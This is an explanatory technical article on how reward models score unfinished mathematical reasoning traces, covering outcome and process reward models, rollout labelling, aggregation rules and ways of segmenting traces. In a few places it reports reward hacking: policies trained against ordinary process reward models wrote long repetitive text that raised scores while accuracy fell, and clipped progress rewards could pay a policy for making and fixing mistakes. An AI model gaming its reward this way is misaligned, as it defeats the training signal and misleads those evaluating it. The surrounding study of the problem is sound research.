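# Scoring Partial Reasoning Traces with Reward Models

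## Reward models and the scoring of unfinished reasoning

A reward model is a neural network that gives a piece of text a numerical score, which is higher for text that is better by some standard. Most reward models are language models with an added output layer that produces a score instead of predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers use these scores to choose among several answers from another model. They also use them as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and is trained to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

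The policy is the model that writes the text. On a mathematics problem, it usually writes out its reasoning before its answer, and the trace is everything it writes, from the first token to the final answer. A score for a finished trace is available only once the trace is complete. Abandoning a hopeless attempt after a tenth of its length, or finding out which part of a long trace deserves credit for its result, requires a score for a prefix, which is the problem together with everything written up to some boundary, the place where the trace is cut.

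A small example shows the difficulty. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. In one of them Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. The solution takes three lines and an answer:

    4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies
    12 × 8 = 96 cookies
    96 / 16 = 6 cookies each
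    Final answer: 6

If this trace is cut after the second line, the prefix holds two complete steps, where a step is a stretch of text that makes one whole move in the reasoning. Both steps are correct and only a division remains, so the prefix should get a high score by any sensible standard. If the trace is cut between the two digits of the second line's result instead, the prefix ends with "12 × 8 = 9", which is false when read as a statement. But a policy that writes numbers digit by digit passes through this point on its way to 96, and its chance of finishing correctly is about the same as it will be one digit later. This prefix should get a high score if the score measures the attempt's chance of success, and a low one if it measures whether the text is true. The score at either point depends on the scorer's training, and there are three common kinds.

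### Three training losses

The most widespread kind learns from preference data: pairs of complete responses to the same prompt, of which a judge liked one better. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives its loss from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which each item has a hidden strength. Write x for the prompt, y_w for the preferred response, y_l for the rejected one and r for the score. The model's probability that the judge prefers y_w is sigmoid(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^-z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

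    loss = -log sigmoid( r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) )

If the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, the loss is 1.31. Scores of 102 and 101 give a loss of 0.31 again, because the loss depends only on the difference. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and it can differ between problems because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The usual design computes the score from the network's internal state at the last token of the response, so the loss is not applied to the output at any earlier token. Such a model will return a score for the cookie solution up to "96 cookies", but its training doesn't determine what that score should be.

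An outcome reward model, or ORM, learns from single answers with a mark of correct or incorrect. Cobbe and colleagues built the first, which they called a verifier; the present name goes back to Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Cobbe's team sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each by its final answer alone. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, T the number of tokens in the solution, and p_t the model's output after token t. The loss is then

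    loss = -(1/T) Σ_t [ c log p_t + (1 - c) log(1 - p_t) ]

Every token gets the same target c, including the correct tokens that come before a mistake. This looks crude for a single solution but makes more sense over many. If 80 per cent of the training solutions that share a prefix end correctly, the loss is lowest at p_t = 0.8. The ORM therefore learns to estimate the success probability, which is the chance that the policy reaches the correct answer when it continues from that prefix. Cobbe and colleagues describe the result as "a token-level value function". They also trained a version with one prediction per finished solution, which learned faster at first but ended up worse. Of the three kinds of scorer, only the ORM has a training target at the mid-calculation cut, because "12 × 8 = 9" receives a target of 1 from every solution that goes on to 96 and then to 6. Its weakness is that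 a solution that reaches 6 by faulty reasoning also gets a target of 1 at every token.

A process reward model, or PRM, has a target at the end of each step. For a solution of K steps, let y_i be 1 if step i is correct and 0 if not, and let r_i be the model's output at the marker that closes step i:

    loss = -Σ_i [ y_i log r_i + (1 - y_i) log(1 - r_i) ]

The loss skips every token except the marker that ends each step, which can be a line break, a blank line or a special token. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, first fine-tuned their policy to write one step per line, then trained the PRM to predict a single label token after the last token of each step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, split solutions at blank lines and used an output layer that produces a number.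 In the cookie solution, such a PRM would have a training target after each line but none after "= 9", so the placement of targets depends on formatting as much as on the reasoning.

In principle, the ORM predicts whether an attempt will reach the correct answer, while the PRM scores the steps written so far, but the difference can be smaller in practice. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's predictions on GSM8K agreed more closely with human step labels than with the final-answer labels used to train it. They warn that this may be specific to the dataset, which seems right because a wrong step in grade-school arithmetic nearly always spoils the answer, so the two kinds of label rarely differ.

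### A PRM's input stops at the boundary

In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) write the standard PRM score for step t as a function of the question, the earlier steps and step t itself. Later steps do not affect the score because the underlying language models process text from left to right and give each position access only to what came before. One pass over a finished solution therefore yields all the step scores, and each is the score the model would have given if the trace had ended at that step.

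That property makes a PRM usable in the middle of a trace, but some steps cannot be judged without the steps that follow. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* gives the example of a proof by induction that states a hypothesis in its second step. Only the derivation in the third and fourth steps shows whether the hypothesis was the right one. The paper adds a second pass that scores the steps in reverse order, and a small network that combines the two scores. With a scorer of 1.5 billion parameters, this raised the average F1 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, from 24.6 to 30.2. But the reverse pass needs the rest of the trace, so it cannot help while the policy is still writing. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) also criticizes PRMs as one-sided, because their scores cover whether the steps so far are correct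 but give no guidance about the paths that could follow.

Some newer PRMs write a critique before they score. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls these generative PRMs. Many of them compute the score as the probability of the token "yes" relative to "no" after the critique. In the survey's formulation, the critique, too, depends only on the problem and the steps so far.

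### Where the step labels come from

A program can easily mark a final answer by comparing it with the answer key, but the intermediate steps have no such key. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still describes getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human marking as the central challenge for process reward models (PRMs).

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, paid people to label each step. The labelers saw the problem, its correct final answer and a solution from the policy, but no reference solution that might bias them towards one route. They labeled a step positive if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and brought the solution closer. A step was neutral if it met every condition but the last, and negative otherwise. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a harder set than GSM8K.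 The team mostly picked solutions that its current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because each of these had to contain a mistake the PRM had missed. The dataset is therefore not a representative sample of the policy's solutions.

Math-Shepherd, an automatic method that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, labels steps without human labelers. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes how a language model receives the question and the first t steps, then completes the solution several times. Each completion is called a rollout. The hard label is 1 if any rollout reaches the correct answer, and the soft label is the share of rollouts that do. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues ran eight rollouts per step. If seven of eight rollouts from "96 cookies" reach the correct answer, 6, the soft label is 0.875 and the hard label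 is 1. Suppose the second line had instead read "10 × 8 = 80 cookies", and one rollout in eight redid the multiplication and got 6. The soft label would fall to 0.125. A human labeler would have marked the step wrong, but the hard label would still be 1 because it measures whether any rollout reaches the correct answer, not whether the step itself is correct.

Rollouts also take a lot of compute. Running eight from each of 16 steps requires 128 per solution. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning* reduces this number with a binary search. The search starts with rollouts from the middle step, moves to the second half if any succeed and to the first half if none do, and repeats the process in that half. Finding the first error among 16 steps takes four rounds, or 32 rollouts. The method depends on rollouts succeeding before a single point in the solution and failing after it.

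Nearly all of this early work follows the first-error convention, a rule for treating the steps after a mistake. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first step with a major mistake, meaning one that states something incorrect or that the policy would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Steps before it count as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect, so a five-step solution that goes wrong at the third step gets the labels 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Lightman and colleagues applied a milder version in which labelling stops at the first wrong step, which leaves 1, 1, 0 and two blanks. They wanted to keep the comparison with outcome labels simple and labelling costs down, because a person checking a solution without an answer key is looking for its first mistake anyway. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues likewise deleted the later steps from their training data. The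 convention suits solutions that never revisit earlier steps. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) argues that it overlooks later steps in which a model repairs its own mistake, and proposes labelling those steps correct.

### From step scores to a trace score

Comparing whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into a single score, which is called aggregation. Suppose a PRM gives the four lines of the cookie solution scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.95.

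| Rule | Calculation | Trace score |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | lowest of the four | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Mean | 3.05 / 4 | 0.76 |
| Last value | score of the final line | 0.95 |

Zhang, Gao and colleagues prefer the minimum because it rates a solution no higher than its weakest step, whereas the mean lets three good steps offset a bad one. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores. Their labelling stops at the first wrong step, so every labelled step follows a run of acceptable ones, and its score estimates the chance that this step is right given that the earlier ones are. By the chain rule of probability, the product then estimates the chance that every step is right. With Uesato's labels, each score already refers to all the steps so far, so the last score alone estimates that chance, and a product would count an early doubt again at each later step.

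Multiplying the step scores also penalises longer solutions. Four steps scored 0.95 each have a product of 0.81, and ten have a product of 0.60. The choice between product and minimum made little difference in Lightman's tests, where selecting solutions by the product solved 78.2 per cent of problems and selecting by the minimum solved 77.6 per cent.

### Three uses, two of which need prefixes

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, which samples N complete answers, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues tested this on 500 MATH problems with N = 1,860. Their PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for their ORM and 69.6 per cent for a majority vote over the final answers. The two reward models had different training data, but a smaller experiment with matched data also favoured the PRM. Cobbe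 and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then fell, which they attributed to the search finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Best-of-N never needs a score for an unfinished trace, because even a PRM scores the steps only after the policy has finished.

Guided search needs a scorer that can rate unfinished reasoning. The policy writes several candidates for the next segment (the text between two neighbouring boundaries), the scorer rates each resulting prefix, and the policy continues from the best. Uesato and colleagues used this method to produce solutions for further training, with 96 candidates per step and at most 15 steps. They had also tried choosing step by step at test time, but in early experiments it did slightly worse than ranking whole solutions, with one to two per cent more wrong final answers. Step-by-step search loses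 a good line of reasoning if it scores badly at one boundary, while a ranking of whole solutions can use everything the policy wrote.

In reinforcement learning, the score becomes the reward. If a preference model or an ORM supplies one reward at the end of the trace, prefixes need no scores. Rewarding the parts separately requires a score at each boundary. Math-Shepherd, for example, used step scores as rewards for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Uesato and colleagues compared whole-solution and step-by-step scoring in a simpler form of training, in which the policy learns to imitate solutions that a reward model selected. The trained policy got 12.7 per cent of final answers wrong when an ORM had selected whole solutions, and 12.9 per cent wrong when a PRM had selected step by step. Among the correct answers, 3.4 and 3.8 per cent respectively rested on faulty reasoning.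 GSM8K problems take only two to eight steps, which leaves little room for step scores to guide the solution, so any advantage from scoring partway through would have to appear on longer traces.

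## Deciding what a segment's score should mean

A score for part of a trace can help only if it measures the right thing for its use. A step can be true without being useful, and a false step may do no harm because the policy corrects it a line later. Between them, published scorers are meant to measure four different quantities, and the training data often doesn't clearly distinguish them.

### Four targets

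The problem is x, the segments are s_1 to s_T, and the prefix that ends with segment t is c_t, so c_0 is the problem alone.

    step validity:        v_t = 1 if s_t is true and follows from c_(t-1), else 0
    error-free prefix:    g_t = v_1 × v_2 × ... × v_t
    success probability:  q_t = Pr(final answer correct | c_t)
    progress:             d_t = q_t - q_(t-1)

Step validity concerns one segment, given what came before it. It becomes hard to apply after a mistake, because a later line can follow correctly from a false one. For this reason, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, label whole prefixes as containing an error or not. Success probability, which Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to predict in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, also belongs to a prefix, but it depends on the policy that continues from there, so the same text has a higher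 value under a stronger policy.

The cookie problem shows how far the four can diverge. Suppose a policy solves it in the six segments below, starting from a success probability of 0.80. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Segment | Step validity | Error-free prefix | Success probability | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies." | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| 2. "Eight is an even number." | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
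| 3. "12 × 8 = 86 cookies." | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | -0.40 |
| 4. "16 doesn't divide 86. Check: 12 × 8 = 96." | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | +0.47 |
| 5. "So each of the 16 people" | none | 0 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 6. "gets 96 / 16 = 6 cookies." | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.03 |

The repair in segment 4 scores highest in the trace by progress but among the lowest by the error-free prefix target, because the prefix still contains the incorrect 86. The remark that eight is even scores as high as any segment by step validity but zero by progress. Segment 5 stops mid-sentence without making a claim, so its validity can't be judged, but the policy's chance of finishing correctly from that point is still well defined. That chance is 0.97, but segment 5 deserves no credit for it because the value comes entirely from the earlier repair.

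Which meaning is most useful depends on how the score will be used. When guided search chooses among continuations of a single prefix, success probability and progress rank them in the same order. The two rankings can differ when a search compares prefixes from different attempts. Success probability is then the better guide, because progress leaves out how promising each attempt already was. Someone auditing a proof wants step validity. Progress is the natural choice for crediting individual segments in training, because a high success probability may be due entirely to earlier text.

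### What survives a change of boundaries

Now suppose we merge segments 3 and 4, so that the false product and its correction form one segment. A judge of step validity must now score a passage that contains an error but ends correctly, and the old scores of 0 and 1 do not determine the new one. The success probabilities at the remaining boundaries do not change, so the merged segment's progress is 0.97 - 0.90 = +0.07, the sum of the old -0.40 and +0.47.

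This holds in general. When the progress of all segments is added up, every intermediate probability appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

    d_1 + d_2 + ... + d_T = (q_1 - q_0) + (q_2 - q_1) + ... + (q_T - q_(T-1))
                          = q_T - q_0

The sum telescopes, in the mathematical term, to the final success probability minus the initial one, wherever the cuts fall. In the example it is 1.00 - 0.80 = 0.20 with six segments or with five. The usual rules for aggregation lack this property, as the same success probabilities show:

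| Trace score | Six segments | Segments 3 and 4 merged |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of progress | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Last value | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Mean | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Removing one line break doubles the product. Two traces with identical reasoning can therefore get different scores because one policy likes short paragraphs.

The identity also holds for a scorer's estimates, however bad, provided that the same estimate serves as the end of one segment and the start of the next, but this does not make the individual shares right. The identity fails if a developer sets negative progress to zero to avoid punishing exploration. The total then becomes 0.60 with six segments and 0.20 with five, and a policy could earn reward by making mistakes and fixing them. Because q_T is 1 for every correct finished trace, the total is the same for all correct traces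 on a problem. Progress divides up the credit for an outcome, so it cannot be used to judge which of two correct solutions has better reasoning.

The error-free prefix target falls in between. Its value at a boundary does not depend on where the other boundaries lie, as long as each cut comes after a complete claim. A cut after "12 × 8 = 9" produces an error that disappears when the next digit completes "96". This contradicts the target's definition, under which an error in a prefix remains in every longer prefix.

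### Why rollout labels mix the targets

Rollouts measure how likely a policy is to reach the correct answer from a given prefix, but many PRMs learn from them as if they measured whether the prefix itself is correct. The two can differ because a strong policy can recover from an incorrect prefix and a weak one can fail even when the prefix is correct.

The hard label counts a step as correct if any rollout succeeds, so it can mislabel both false and correct steps. In the cookie trace, the policy recovers from "12 × 8 = 86" half the time. The chance that eight rollouts all fail is 1 in 256, so the false step almost always gets a positive label. On a difficult problem where the policy succeeds once in ten tries from a correct prefix, all eight rollouts fail 43 per cent of the time, and the correct step gets a negative label. Running more rollouts makes correct steps less likely to get negative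 labels, but makes false steps more likely to get positive ones.

Soft labels, the share of rollouts that succeed, avoid the threshold but are noisy. With eight rollouts at each boundary, the estimated progress of segment 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.18 around its true value of 0.10, so a reliable estimate requires far more rollouts.

A step score can also lie on a continuum between the soft and hard labels. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives such a score from a form of reinforcement learning that penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. The score is (1/η) log E[e^(ηr)], where r is 1 for a correct completion and 0 for a wrong one, the average E runs over completions by the starting policy, and η is a constant. Since r is always 0 or 1, the score equals (1/η) log(1 + q(e^η - 1)), which always rises with q. A small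 η gives back the soft label, and a very large one approaches the hard label. At η = 10, one of the settings in the paper, one success in 16 completions gives a score of 0.72. The paper reports gains of about 1 per cent on GSM8K and 2 to 3 per cent on MATH in best-of-N. But it ranks solutions by their lowest step score, and exact scores would produce the same ranking for any η, so the gain has to come from how well the network learns the rescaled labels.

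Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared PRMs trained on rollout labels, on a 72-billion-parameter language model's verdicts on each step, and on the human labels of PRM800K. The model's verdicts and one set of rollout labels cover the same 860,000 solutions. In the results below, best-of-8 accuracy is averaged over seven benchmarks. ProcessBench F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, averaged over four problem sets.

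| Source of labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge model (new data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The model trained on human labels is much better at finding errors than the others, and it used the least data. In best-of-8, the order of the last three rows reverses, though the differences are small. A plain majority vote scored 66.2, higher than all four. The reversal makes sense if the rollout-trained model predicts outcomes, because best-of-8 checks only the final answer. On 259 Omni-MATH solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, the model trained on Math-Shepherd labels located the error in 1.2 per cent of cases, compared with 28.2 per cent for the model trained on human labels.

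The results by difficulty suggest that weak policies are part of the problem. On GSM8K, the new rollout labels did better than human labels, 74.0 against 68.2. On the competition problems of OlympiadBench, the rollout-trained model recognised only 41.3 per cent of fully correct solutions as correct, compared with 97.1 per cent for the judge-trained model. A model would raise such false alarms if it had been trained on many sound steps marked as failures because the policy could not finish the problem.

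The best way to aggregate step scores also depends on the training target. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues got the best results by using the last step's score for PRMs trained on rollouts, and the product or minimum of the step scores for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. Multiplying success probabilities would count doubt about early steps more than once, as it would with Uesato's labels.

To fix this, they kept only the solutions where the rollouts and the judge model placed the first error at the same step. About 40 per cent of the 860,000 remained, and a PRM trained on these performed as well as the judge-trained one on ProcessBench. On a larger set filtered the same way, hard labels gave clearly better results than soft ones, although the two had performed nearly equally before filtering. The final 7-billion-parameter PRM reached an F1 of 73.5 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 67.6. Filtering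 discards the cases where validity and success probability conflict, so recoverable mistakes such as "12 × 8 = 86" tend to drop out of the training data.

### A score with its own reliability

Li and colleagues keep success probability as the target and deal with the noise. If K of N rollouts succeed, an ordinary PRM learns the fraction K/N as though it were exact. Their model, BetaPRM, outputs two numbers at each step: a mean μ, which serves as the usual score, and a concentration κ, which is high when the model is sure of that mean. Together they describe a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1, for the unknown success probability q. Training maximises the probability of the observed count:

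    q ~ Beta(μκ, (1 - μ)κ)
    K ~ Binomial(N, q)
    loss = -log Pr(K | N, μ, κ) + λ |μ - K/N| κ

The last term penalises confidence where the mean disagrees with the count. It adjusts only κ, because training blocks its effect on μ. The uncertainty about a step is then σ = sqrt(μ(1 - μ)/(κ + 1)). For a score of 0.5, σ is 0.25 when κ = 3 and 0.05 when κ = 99.

The experiments used mathematics problems with images and 16 rollouts per prefix. With four base models, choosing the best of 16 solutions by mean score, less a penalty for uncertain steps, beat an ordinary PRM by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average. Li and colleagues also used the uncertainty to decide how much to sample. Their procedure stops once the leading solution's pessimistic score exceeds every other solution's optimistic score, and otherwise restarts a promising alternative from just before a doubtful step. This used 17 to 34 per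 cent fewer tokens than always sampling 16 solutions, with slightly higher accuracy. The concentration provides information that the score alone does not. When they replaced the learned σ with sqrt(μ(1 - μ)), which any PRM can supply, accuracy fell in all eight comparisons and token use rose in seven.

BetaPRM was only slightly better than the ordinary PRM at finding wrong steps. On a benchmark with human step labels, it scored between 61.0 and 62.9, while the ordinary PRM scored between 60.7 and 62.2. This is expected because modelling the noise in K does not remove the bias. If the policy recovers from a certain kind of mistake in 15 out of 16 rollouts, the model can learn to give that mistake a high score, with high confidence that the rollouts justify.

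### Tying step scores to the outcome

Conditional reward modelling, from Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, changes the target instead. It defines a wrong state as one from which the trace can no longer yield the correct answer, and trains a model to output h(t), the probability that step t enters a wrong state given that no earlier step did. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of still being on course after step t is

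    S(t) = (1 - h(1)) × (1 - h(2)) × ... × (1 - h(t))

and each step's reward is the change in its logarithm:

    r_t = log(1 - h(t)) = log S(t) - log S(t-1)

The rewards add up to log S(T), so this is progress on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the step scores is legitimate for the same reason as with Lightman's labels. Training uses the final answer and, for wrong answers, the step z at which the first wrong state occurs:

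    correct answer:  loss = -log S(T)
    wrong answer:    loss = -log(1 - S(T)) - log[ S(z-1) × h(z) ]

The construction has two limits. First, S(t) can never rise, because no factor exceeds 1. If the model predicts h = 0.4 for "12 × 8 = 86", S stays at or below 0.6 however well a later segment repairs the error, and the reward for the repair is at most zero. Second, S(T) may change with how the trace is cut. The network predicts h at each boundary, and training does not force the factor 1 − h for a merged segment to equal the product of the factors for its two parts. The telescoping sum is still exact for any one way of cutting the trace.

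Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained all the models they compared on Math-Shepherd data, so their values of z come from rollouts and share the biases of rollout labels. In best-of-128 on 500 MATH problems, with a 3-billion-parameter scorer, their method reached 56.6 per cent, compared with 54.6 for an ordinary PRM and 55.8 for PQM, a PRM trained to rank steps. The advantage was larger in guided search with 100 samples and a 7-billion-parameter scorer, where their method reached 64.1 per cent and the best alternative 61.1. This search kept several attempts going at once, so it had to compare prefixes from unrelated attempts, which S(t) is meant to score on the same scale.

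A 7-billion-parameter policy trained by reinforcement learning with this method, without any answer checking, reached 77.8 per cent on the same MATH problems. It reached 71.6 per cent with the ordinary PRM and 76.2 per cent when only correct final answers were rewarded. The policies trained with the ordinary PRM and with PQM began to write long, repetitive text, and their scores kept rising while accuracy fell. Zhang, Shan and colleagues say their method resisted this because it links steps to the outcome. It probably also helps that every reward is zero or negative, so a policy gains nothing by adding steps.

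An ablation shows that accuracy depends heavily on labels for where the errors are. Removing the loss term for z, so that the model learned only from final answers, cut best-of-128 accuracy from 56.6 to 38.2 per cent, below the 44.8 per cent from majority voting. Using a tenth of the location labels raised accuracy to 47.6 per cent, and using half raised it to 55.0 per cent.

### Learning prefix errors from outcomes alone

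Jia and colleagues train a PRM from final answers only, without rollouts or step labels. The model outputs p_t, the probability that the prefix up to step t contains an error. A trace is wrong if any of its prefixes contains an error, so its true label is the maximum of the prefix labels. This is multiple instance learning, in which a label is available for a bag of items but not for the individual items.

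The obvious method is to take the largest p_t as the prediction for the trace and compare it with the outcome. When Jia and colleagues tried this, the model soon output nearly zero at every step but the last, where it jumped. It had turned into an ORM. The final prefix contains the entire trace, so the model can get the outcome right there and ignore the rest. Their solution is a weighted average in which higher predictions weigh more:

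    p = Σ_t w_t p_t,   with w_t = e^(p_t/α) / Σ_j e^(p_j/α)

Training then minimises the cross-entropy between p and the outcome, which is 1 for a wrong answer. The constant α sets how far the average leans towards the maximum. Take a wrong solution of four steps whose first error is in step 3:

| Predictions for the four prefixes | Maximum | Weighted average, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (true labels) | 1.00 | 0.73 |
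| 0, 0, 0, 1 (only the end) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (everything wrong) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The maximum does not distinguish between these. The weighted average penalises waiting until the end. That penalty alone would favour calling everything wrong, but the sound opening steps also occur in solutions that succeed, where a prediction of 1 is heavily penalised.

The paper's main theorem also depends on that counterweight. For a small enough α, the true prefix labels uniquely minimize the expected loss, provided that the ratio of sound prefixes' frequency in failed traces to their frequency in successful ones is not too large. For a single sound prefix, that ratio is (1 - q)/q, where q is the policy's probability of success from that prefix. If the policy almost always fails from a correct prefix, outcomes alone provide little evidence that the prefix is correct.

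A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the Math-Shepherd solutions without their step labels reached an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for the same base model trained on the rollout labels and 38.1 for PQM. Its best-of-N average over three policies was 55.2 per cent, compared with 53.8 per cent for the model trained on the rollout labels. On Omni-MATH, which has the hardest problems, its F1 was 19.9, below PQM's 24.5. These runs used α = 1, which was chosen on one of the four ProcessBench sets, although the theorem requires a small α. Jia and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off, since a very small α concentrates the training signal on a single prefix.

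The method did much better with cleaner labels. In a test on PRM800K, each solution had a single label for whether human annotators had found any error in it. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these labels averaged 64.3, close to the score of the same model trained on every step label. Replacing a fifth of the correct solutions with flawed ones labeled "correct" lowered the average only to 62.0. Right answers reached by wrong reasoning therefore seem to do limited damage, and most of the gap from 40.2 must have other causes, including the different base model and training solutions.

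All of these experiments assume that an error, once made, stays in the trace. For reasoning that revises itself, Jia and colleagues propose replacing the prefix with a graph of the claims currently in force, in which a correction deletes the claim it retracts. After segment 4 of the cookie trace, the graph would contain 8 dozen and 96 cookies but not 86, and the predicted error probability could fall again. They report no experiments with this graph. A program applying it would have to work out which earlier text each correction retracts, and line breaks do not show this.

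## Cutting a trace into segments

A PRM scores a trace at step boundaries, but a policy writes one unbroken stream of tokens, so a developer has to decide where the boundaries go. This is hardest for reasoning models, which write long reasoning with checks and corrections before they answer. *TRACES* (2026), a study of when to stop such reasoning early, reviews the methods in use and finds no agreed definition of a step.

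The passage below is an invented solution to the cookie problem in the style of a reasoning model:

    Okay, so I need the total number of cookies first. Four batches of two dozen is

    4 × 2 = 8 dozen,

    and a dozen is 12, so that's 12 × 8 = 86 cookies. Then 86 / 16 = 5.375. Wait, that isn't a whole number. 12 × 8 is 96, so it's 96 / 16 = 6.

    Alternatively, each batch is 24 cookies, and 4 × 24 = 96. Same total. So each person gets 6.

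The common methods cut the trace in very different places. For simplicity, anything between two spaces counts as one token in the fixed budget. The cuts shown in the last two rows are plausible guesses, because the actual cuts depend on the model.

| Method | Segments | Where the cuts fall |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 4 | after "two dozen is", "8 dozen," and "96 / 16 = 6." |
| Sentence ends | 8 | after every full stop that a space or line break follows |
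| Sentence end plus blank line | 2 | before "Alternatively" |
| Every 20 tokens | 4 | after "4 × 2 =", "86 / 16 =" and "Alternatively," |
| Words such as "wait" | 3 | before "Wait" and "Alternatively" |
| High-entropy tokens | 5 | before "so that's", "Wait", "so it's" and "Same" |
| A language model, or the policy itself | 4 | before "Then", "Wait" and "Alternatively" |

### Three faults

One fault is a cut inside a thought, such as the one after "4 × 2 =". A PRM trained on complete steps had no training target there, so its output could be anything. Zheng and colleagues argue in their survey that PRMs penalise valid partial steps because the cut came at a syntactically awkward point, so the low score is little evidence about the logic. They consider the problem worst in code, where lines are nested and depend on one another. Scoring after every line adds noise and breaks the syntax, while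 scoring once per function loses most of the detail a PRM is meant to provide. The argument is plausible, but the survey includes no experiment measuring the size of the effect.

A segment can also hold several thoughts. The third blank-line segment contains a wrong product, a wrong quotient, the realization that something is wrong, the correction and the right quotient. As with the merged segments in the previous section, a single score for the whole segment does not show where the mistake was.

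The remaining fault is a segment that makes no claim, such as "Okay, so I need the total number of cookies first." A PRM scores it anyway. Three such segments scored 0.8 each would cut a product of step scores by almost half, even though nothing in them is wrong. Shorter segments mix fewer thoughts, but more of them will start or stop mid-thought or make no claim, so changing the segment length alone cannot remove all three faults.

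### Blank lines and sentence ends

The most common method is to cut at blank lines, which takes almost no computation and works while the policy is still writing. It relies on the policy leaving a blank line between thoughts and nowhere else, but many policies also leave one around each equation. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy in which five consecutive segments belong to a single simplification, with explanations in some and the matching equations in others. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which describes a panel of language models that looks for flaws in traces, notes that a blank line can also interrupt a piece of code, a multi-line derivation or a list of cases.

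Other policies write too few blank lines. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a reproduction study with a method fixed in advance, told its models to put each step on its own line, then cut their traces at blank lines. A model that followed the instruction literally produced a trace with no boundaries. The study had to exclude 14 of a Mistral model's traces on a sample of 100 GSM8K problems. Thirteen of them had fewer than two blank-line segments, but all 14 had at least two when cut at single line breaks. The share of excluded traces ranged from 0 to 14 per cent across four models, so differences in formatting partly affected the comparison between them.

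Compute limits can also affect where a trace is cut. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cuts at blank lines but allows at most 100 segments, because its analysis takes a lot of compute, and merges neighbours when there are more. A trace with 140 segments becomes 60 single segments and 40 merged pairs. Whether two thoughts share a segment therefore depends on the length of the rest of the trace.

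Cutting at sentence ends gives finer segments and takes just as little compute. *TRACES* argues against it because a step in mathematics usually takes several sentences. In the cookie passage, for example, "Same total." means nothing without the sentence before it. Cutting at every full stop would also split 5.375 in two.

Wang and colleagues cut only where a sentence end is followed by a blank line. This keeps the first sentence of the cookie passage whole, but it leaves only one boundary, so everything up to the corrected answer becomes a single segment. The rule still cuts long traces finely, with an average of 154 segments of about 85 tokens each on 1,920 traces that a reasoning model wrote for problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. They describe the rule as a stopgap until someone builds a dedicated segmentation model, and warn that any count of flaws per step depends on how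 finely the rule cuts.

### Token budgets and marker words

Cutting a trace by a fixed token budget works on text in any format and sets the number of scores in advance. For example, a 12,800-token trace cut every 128 tokens needs 100 scores. This method ignores the content, so cuts can fall anywhere and the segments are fragments. In the cookie passage, two of the three cuts fall between an equals sign and the result.

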